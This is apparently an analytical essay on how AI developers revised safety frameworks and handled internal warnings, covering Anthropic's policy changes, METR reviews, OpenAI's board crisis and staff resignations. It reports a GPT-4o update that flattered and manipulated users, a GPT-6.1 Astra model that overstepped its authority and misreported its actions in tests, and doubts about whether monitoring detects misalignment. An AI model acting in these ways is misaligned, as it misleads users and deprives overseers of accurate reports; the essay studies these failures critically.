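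When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had passed most of the tests that might have ruled out its ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold for this ability. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the model's system card, none of the 16 thought that three months of work on tools and software around the model could make it capable of replacing such a researcher.

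A unanimous survey of 16 people is less conclusive than it sounds. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of that size would have missed all of them 19% of the time. With 95% confidence, the survey can rule out only that more than about 17% of researchers held that view. The bigger problem is that many of the employees, though they knew the company and the model well, owned shares and would have known which answer was inconvenient. Anthropic could reduce that problem with a larger, anonymous survey that questions people who give reassuring answers as closely as people who give alarming ones.

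Anthropic acknowledged the weakness on 10 February 2026, writing that confidently ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle doubt because the company did the protective work without first settling disputes about the test.

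Anthropic's broader risk report, published the same month, put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low". METR reviewed the report and did not think it adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) explained in May that it still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. Its earlier review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had also relied partly on the fact that the public had by then used the model for weeks without a known incident (METR, 2026). Such experience provides some evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

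### Old and new wording

Two weeks after admitting how hard its threshold was to rule out, Anthropic replaced its whole framework. Companies had already made several other changes.

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model that could copy itself and survive without help would trigger stronger safeguards | Such a model triggers more testing and faster preparation |
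| OpenAI, April 2025 | No provision for what rivals do | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |

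Before OpenAI can use its 2025 clause to lower its safeguards, it must confirm that a rival has released such a system, announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The announcement would let outsiders see when OpenAI used the clause. But the least careful company could still lead all the others to lower their standards, because OpenAI has promised only to remain somewhat more protective than its rival.

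Google DeepMind had taken a similar step two months earlier, in February 2025. It described its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the safeguards it requires once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards already did not have to stop highly skilled employees working for a foreign government, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

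Anthropic gave two reasons in its list of changes. First, it argued that the main danger from weapons advice would come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get one by defeating its safeguards than through a theft. Second, it argued that few employees could steal a model. In the first argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that a thief might post the model online for large numbers of people to use. The second is stronger, though the risk also depends on how tempting the theft would be. Even if the reasoning was right, Anthropic relaxed its standard just before it first had to meet it.

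The February 2026 revision went much further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with that public commitment. The new framework separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

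The July edition of the new framework requires delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it must wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither rule covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic thinks such a race is likely enough to prepare for. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

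Some of the new rules are stricter. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as risky. It must show the full report to at least 200 employees. This requirement was weakened in July 2026; before then, it covered all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

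California's Senate Bill 53 did little to prevent these changes. It requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them decide most of the content. According to Gallagher, Anthropic met the requirement with a separate and thinner document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could then rewrite its more demanding policy without changing its legal duties.

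### The companies' defence

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, defended the change partly by arguing that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

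There is a strong argument against thresholds that trigger severe consequences. The people who interpret the tests know what an alarming result would do to the company, and motivated reasoning can affect them even when they mean to be honest. A rule that demands less may therefore produce more candid results. Events since February 2026 give this some support. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's reading in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But its models had also become more capable, which would have justified a higher estimate under any policy. Candour also helps only if somebody acts on it, and Anthropic could report a danger frankly and then change nothing.

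Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic likewise argues in the policy itself that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

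Under the rule for when acting is worthwhile, this is a claim that e, the share of the expected harm that a pause would prevent, is small, which may well be true. But Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment because of a forecast about its rivals. It also says it hopes to influence the industry by setting an example, and breaking a promise sets an example too. If its example does influence other companies, a pause would prevent more harm than Anthropic's market share suggests.

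The companies also say that they set their first thresholds badly, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In 2024 Anthropic concluded that a model meeting its original threshold for copying itself wouldn't need ASL-3 protection. Anthropic had also promised to run its full set of tests every three months, a deadline it once missed by three days, and found that this schedule made teams repeat hasty tests instead of improving them. A policy written in 2023 was bound to contain guesses, and keeping to all of them would have wasted effort that could have made models safer.

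Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had expected competition to undo the commitments. In July 2024 they wrote that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment for competitive reasons 19 months later.

### A moving threshold for automated research

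Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research more often than any other threshold. In March 2025 it set two levels: a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and one that could dramatically speed up progress. In the July 2026 edition, the first level is a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The second requires AI progress to double, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation.

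Anthropic defines doubling the pace of AI progress as making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind the best models by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. To count as doubled, progress must also be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in the fastest long period before AI contributed much to the research.

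In the July revision, Anthropic also says that AI could double the pace of progress without crossing the threshold if it only offset a slowdown, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. Suppose an index of model ability used to rise by ten points a year, but would now rise by only five without AI's help because the easy improvements have run out. If AI's help brings the increase back up to ten, AI has doubled the pace of progress, but the index is rising no faster than before.

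That is a defensible definition of runaway progress, but it makes a poor early warning. In the example, AI already does half the work of improving AI. If the other obstacles eased, progress would double at once, and no earlier threshold would have prompted the company to prepare. The policy acknowledges that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

The new definition took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applied it to models as they stood on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

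METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR read this to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold is a factor of two, which falls within METR's range, so an honest reader could conclude either that Anthropic had crossed it or that it had not, and whichever side has the burden of proof will lose the argument.

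The classification also affects whether Anthropic must get an outside review. Its policy automatically requires a full review only if a risk report leaves out important information and covers a model that Anthropic considers highly capable. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange a review, which may be private, only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The company invited METR in anyway and gave it a great deal of internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but the public can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

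### Two outside assessments

In July 2026 a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that each company had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if its systems approached certain danger thresholds. They thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

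Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs. Meta rose from sixth to fourth even though the reviewers thought it had weakened its commitments, so a better rank doesn't necessarily mean a stricter policy.

The institute has campaigned for strong action on AI risk since well before its 2023 pause letter, and its panel included Stuart Russell and others who share its concerns. A panel of sceptics might have given very different grades. The charge that companies weakened or dropped their pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the documents. Anthropic's wording confirms the charge. OpenAI's framework still required safeguards during the development of a Critical model at the end of 2025,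 so the panel has a stronger case that OpenAI weakened its commitment than that it dropped it. In its framework at that time, as METR quotes it, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical level and the company couldn't reduce the risk. To check the charge against Meta, outsiders would have to compare that sentence with whatever has replaced it.

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined whether Anthropic had good reason to call the risk from misaligned models low. They guessed that the risk was low, mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and gave less credit to its safeguards and training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its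 methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring also looked weaker in examples withheld from the public version than in the published evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the critical review or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic rests on what the models can't yet do, so it becomes less valid as models become more capable, and a headline saying that METR agreed would mislead.

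Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet publish structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. If Cotra is right, giving auditors more access won't be enough until companies state more precisely what evidence would prove their claims wrong.

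### Learning or normalization

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that judges each revision by its direction and by whether it follows new safety information or competitive events. They expect companies that are learning to qualify or strengthen their thresholds, and companies that are normalizing deviance to adopt more permissive language and further entrench provisions about competitors.

| Revision | Safety reason given | Competitive reason or nearby release |
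|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A year's experience of testing | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | None specific to the clause | Rivals are the stated reason; OpenAI released its o3 model the next day |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | An argument about who might misuse a model, without new test results | Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Difficulty of specifying tests and safeguards in advance | Competition is the main stated reason |
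| Anthropic, July 2026 | Discussion of what the research threshold should capture | New risk report due the next month |

The clauses about rivals fit normalization best. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all added one within about a year, and all three cited what other companies might do as the reason. Anthropic's October 2024 revision looks more like learning, since the company described specific problems with its tests and how it meant to fix them. The other changes are harder to classify.

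A release close to a revision is weak evidence of normalization, because these companies release models so often. If together they release two notable models a month, a revision on a random date has about a 60% chance of falling within a week of a release. If normalization raised that chance to 90%, each such revision would be 1.5 times as likely under normalization as under coincidence. Five of them would raise the probability of normalization from 50% to 88%. But four of the five revisions in the table come from one company, where the same people made them for overlapping reasons. If the five amount to only two independent observations, the probability would rise only to 69%.

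The test also separates safety information from competitive pressure, although a single result can provide both. When Anthropic found that it could no longer easily rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it learned something about its models and thresholds, but also that its policy might soon become very expensive to follow. If a company revises its policy after such a result, either the safety information or the competitive pressure could explain the change.

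The direction of a change can also be misleading. Barkett and colleagues count a qualified threshold as a sign of learning, but Anthropic's qualification of July 2026 made its threshold harder to cross. A company can also easily tighten rules that its models are far from triggering. The threshold Anthropic added in March 2025 for models that could help moderately resourced governments develop weapons had no immediate effect on its releases.

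Revisions made when a model is close to a threshold are therefore the most informative. A company that learns should sometimes respond to an alarming result by tightening a rule that is about to cost it money. Of the revisions in the table, those of May 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 came when a model was near a threshold or when Anthropic was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed one. All three reduced what an alarming result would require or made the threshold harder to reach. That favours normalization, or a deliberate trade-off, over learning. But three revisions by one company can't settle which it was, especially as Anthropic gave its reasons openly and some of them were good. Dated internal drafts would be better evidence. If they showed that Anthropic had begun to redefine its research threshold before anyone knew how the July models would score, the case for learning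 would be much stronger.

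## What staff and boards can do when a warning is overruled

When a company's leaders overrule a warning, the people who gave it can keep objecting or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of what people do when a firm, party or state gets worse. For example, a railway customer can complain about late trains (voice) or switch to a lorry company (exit).

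### Voice and exit

Hirschman argued that objecting works better when people could also leave, because leaders can easily ignore somebody who will stay whatever happens. Suppose a safety team of 30 wants a precaution that would cost the company $50 million, and each resignation would cost it $3 million in recruitment and lost work. If all 30 credibly threaten to resign, the company could lose $90 million, so agreeing to the precaution is cheaper. But if 14 have already left, the other 16 can threaten a loss of only $48 million, and the company saves money by refusing.

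The people who leave first are often those who care most about quality. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries, partly because the customers who would have complained loudest had stopped using it.

Leaving also doesn't protect anyone from a danger to the public. A researcher who resigns from an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds, whereas a driver who sells a bad car is rid of it. Hirschman saw that people may therefore stay in an organization they distrust, because they fear it would get even worse without them. Others resign to object from outside.

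| Option | What it may cost the dissenter | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Object to managers or directors | Good working relationships, promotion | Usually nothing |
| Talk to a journalist anonymously | Their job, if the company identifies them | Somebody is worried, but not how many others are |
| Sign an open letter | Little if the company's leaders sign too, a lot if they object | How many people will put their names to a claim |
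| Resign quietly | Salary, unvested shares, influence | Very little, since people leave for many reasons |
| Resign and explain why | All of that, plus future job offers | One person's reasons, and how much they gave up |

Two OpenAI employees raised their concerns inside the company by emailing executives before the Hugging Face incident. The public learned of this only because reporters later saw the emails. Directors can go further and replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors tried to do in November 2023 after two disputes about safety reviews.

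### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had created a Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. In May 2026, the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard testimony from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2021. She said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," Toner said, according to *Musk v. Altman*, daily trial coverage by the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

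The Indian outlet Madhyamam, retelling an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that the test took place in India on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied that the test used GPT-4, then confirmed it once the investigation came out. There is therefore little doubt that the test happened, but it is unclear who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not learn of the test at the time, yet somebody at the company must have known of the plan in order to advise against it.

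The other dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Toner testified that it came out without a safety board review, and that Altman told directors it didn't need one. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Reports differ on whether the board reviewed that model.

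Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, for an expert opinion. Piedmont Exedra reported him as saying that, on the lawyers' version of the facts, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was right about the principle, because nobody knew the model was safe when OpenAI decided to release it. Toner said the safety board's procedures had become "less slapdash" over time, so objections may have had some effect. She still worried about the safety board's "fragility".

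### The firing and return of Sam Altman

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. In 2023 he confided concerns about Altman to Toner, and he wrote a report at other directors' request. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to the safe development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from Sutskever's testimony that the board voted 4–0 on 17 November to remove Altman. Hundreds of employees then said they would leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Within five days the board reinstated Altman, with Sutskever's support.

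The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but the staff's threat to leave proved stronger. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because employees could leave without losing their careers. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

Some employees joined the revolt out of concern for safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the risks of AGI at OpenAI, signed the letter calling for Altman's return. According to a report carried by Sarkari Forms, she told the jury she had feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many employees thought the board had no reason to worry.

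The directors themselves mainly cited distrust as their reason for firing Altman. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and raised concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman rejected such descriptions under oath (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing and found a breakdown in trust. According to a summary OpenAI published, the firm concluded that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development.

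These accounts mostly fit together, because a director could distrust Altman without thinking any current product was dangerous. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board in that position can't judge a safety warning properly, because much of what it knows about the company's models comes through the chief executive. But the directors did not fire Altman to stop a particular dangerous release, and the case does not prove that OpenAI overrode an alarming test.

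WilmerHale found that the board had the right to fire Altman but that his conduct did not require it to (Fortune, 2024). It also found that the directors acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond (Good Morning America). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get clear reasons from them and called the affair "amateur city" (Courthouse News). The directors may have feared that Altman would rally the staff if they gave him notice. He was able to anyway, and employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and directors who had given them no specific examples of what he had done wrong.

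No court has decided whether Altman misled directors about safety. At trial, jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The testimony is still better evidence than anonymous interviews, because witnesses can face penalties for lying and opposing lawyers can question them. But Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers chose to call Campbell and to play Toner's recorded testimony.

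Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman rejoined it in March 2024. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to the board that August. The firing failed to strengthen oversight of the chief executive, and probably weakened it for at least nine months.

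### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means the processing power of AI chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to that and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

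One of these people said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. Spread evenly over four years, it would have been 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that computing power had since tripled, the team's yearly share would have been less than 2% of the new total. OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of the promised amount in the fourth year. On that reading, it had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team in May 2024, but there was then no team to receive the rest.

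Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, so he had objected before he quit. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it would move them to other work.

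Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board dispute, because Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If that source is right, OpenAI's leaders were already giving the work a low priority when they advertised it.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing than on theories about controlling future ones. This could have been a sound research decision, since chips were scarce, the team's more ambitious ideas might have failed, and testing existing models can find real faults. But OpenAI had told the public something different ten months earlier, and it explained the change only after both of the team's leaders had left. In the same month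 it created a committee to advise on safety and security decisions across all its projects.

### What resignations show

Leike ended his public farewell by urging OpenAI's remaining staff to change its culture, telling them "I am counting on you" (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April 2024 and refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, estimated that August that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He told Goldman, "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

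Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left, and some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI repeated that it was proud of its safety record. Still, losing 14 of 30 people would have left the others with less bargaining power, as in the earlier example. Kokotajlo thought the departures would also affect the views of those who stayed, since people learn what counts as reasonable from the majority around them. Later in 2024 OpenAI closed Campbell's team, which studied the company's readiness for AGI, and she testified that about half the team left the company.

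One resignation in protest is weak evidence that a company is reckless. Suppose each member of a team of 30 has a 2% chance of resigning in protest in any year at a careful company and a 10% chance at a reckless one. At least one person will resign in 45% of years at the careful company and 96% at the reckless one, so learning that someone has resigned in protest only about doubles the odds that the company is reckless. Five or more such resignations in a year would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen about once in 3,000 years at the careful company and in nearly one year in five at the reckless one. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues who share an office and a circle of friends often don't.

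Outsiders also need to know why each person left. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced that he was leaving, partly to write poetry, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) included him in its coverage of experts warning of AI's dangers. People who leave are self-selected, because a researcher who thinks the risks are acceptable has no reason to resign over them. But employees who stay are also self-selected, and many own shares. A survey of current staff, like the one Anthropic used to judge whether its model could replace a junior researcher, leaves out everyone who has already quit in alarm.

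People who leave can take their influence elsewhere. ABC15 notes that Leike joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded after leaving over concerns about governance. Their departure gave safety-minded researchers control of a leading company, but it also gave OpenAI a new competitor. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that in November 2022, rumours about Anthropic's chatbot led Altman to order one as quickly as possible. A person involved recalled that staff suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

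### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI systems would begin designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

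Two years earlier, only thirteen people had signed the "right to warn" letter, and those still at OpenAI had signed anonymously. This time the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. This made signing much safer, and some employees may have signed partly because their bosses had. The new letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI had reached the top of these companies, but not that staff were revolting, since the signatories mostly agreed with their employers and did not threaten to leave.

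Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". Their answer is the one Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment, that one company stopping alone would prevent little harm, while all of them slowing down together could prevent much more. Somebody who believes this can consistently sign the letter and keep building, but somebody who simply doesn't want to stop can use the same argument as an excuse. A government could reveal which signatories are sincere by offering binding limits on every company, because sincere signatories should accept them even if the limits badly hurt their own firms. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down, and the letter does not solve that problem.

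Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training while they investigated what their agents had done, partly in response to the letter and the concerns behind it. But on 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports both the pauses and the new training.

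### A resignation that serving colleagues endorsed

The researcher, Jacob Coxon, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he was probably not promoting the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried about what the pressure to keep up would lead to. His resignation was therefore more a forecast than a report of misconduct. Similarly, The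 Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but did not call it fake.

Two senior Anthropic researchers then publicly agreed with parts of his message. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both still worked at Anthropic and used their own names, so their posts were hard to dismiss as complaints from people who had left on bad terms. The posts confirmed what people at Anthropic believe about the danger, but not that the company acts irresponsibly.

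Their beliefs weren't new either. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question specified losing control of AI. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same as Coxon. His post was unusual mainly because it got more than 115 million views.

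Amodei published an essay that month calling for the industry to slow down, and some other executives supported him. President Trump called such appeals a "hoax", and both companies kept developing stronger models, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reports. Coxon may have helped prompt the essay, but Amodei had already signed the July letter. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Pachocki had also written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

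### Researchers and managers in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and by November several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

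This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. Both could be true if executives are frightened of AI but believe competition leaves them no choice. The dispute would then be about what to do, and showing executives another alarming test would change little. If they have underestimated the danger, as some employees believe, better information might help. Anonymous interviews can't settle which explanation is right, because employees see executives' decisions more clearly than their beliefs.

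The interviews can't show how common the worry is either. If the two companies together employ 10,000 people, two dozen sources are about a quarter of one percent of them, and a reporter looking for a story about danger will hear more from worried employees than from others. But with that many sources, Mills probably wasn't relying on one or two people with a grudge. An anonymous survey of all technical staff would be much more informative, especially if it asked separately how likely a catastrophe is and whether the company should delay its next model.

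OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Its spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The Hugging Face incident is evidence for Anthropic's view, since most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Keeping the strongest models internal would also leave the public with less information, because companies usually publish system cards only at release. California would still receive summaries of the risks from internal use, but few people besides the employees working with those models could tell whether the summaries were right.

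## What separates the warnings companies acted on from those they overrode

In each of the four decisions compared here, staff at OpenAI or Anthropic saw something worrying before a release. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The companies held back in the other three. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and later cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

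| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Astra, August 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Some testers felt its behaviour was off, but other tests looked good | It found and exploited unknown flaws in major software | High scores on hacking tests, and expert assessments | It overstepped its authority and misreported its actions in tests |
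| Who held it | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff and some outside testers | OpenAI staff, who told the White House | OpenAI staff |
| Written rule | None on this fault | None that required the restriction | Safeguards during development and before release | A promise to let such faults block a launch |
| Cost of delay | Probably low | Sales of its strongest model | Slower research and extra computing power | Probably modest |
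| Decision | Release | Access for selected partners only | Pause some work, then release with restrictions | Cancel the launch |
| How long it lasted | Four days, then withdrawal | About two months | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | OpenAI abandoned this version |

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

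Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The standard tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts alone but launched it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the user trial over the testers.

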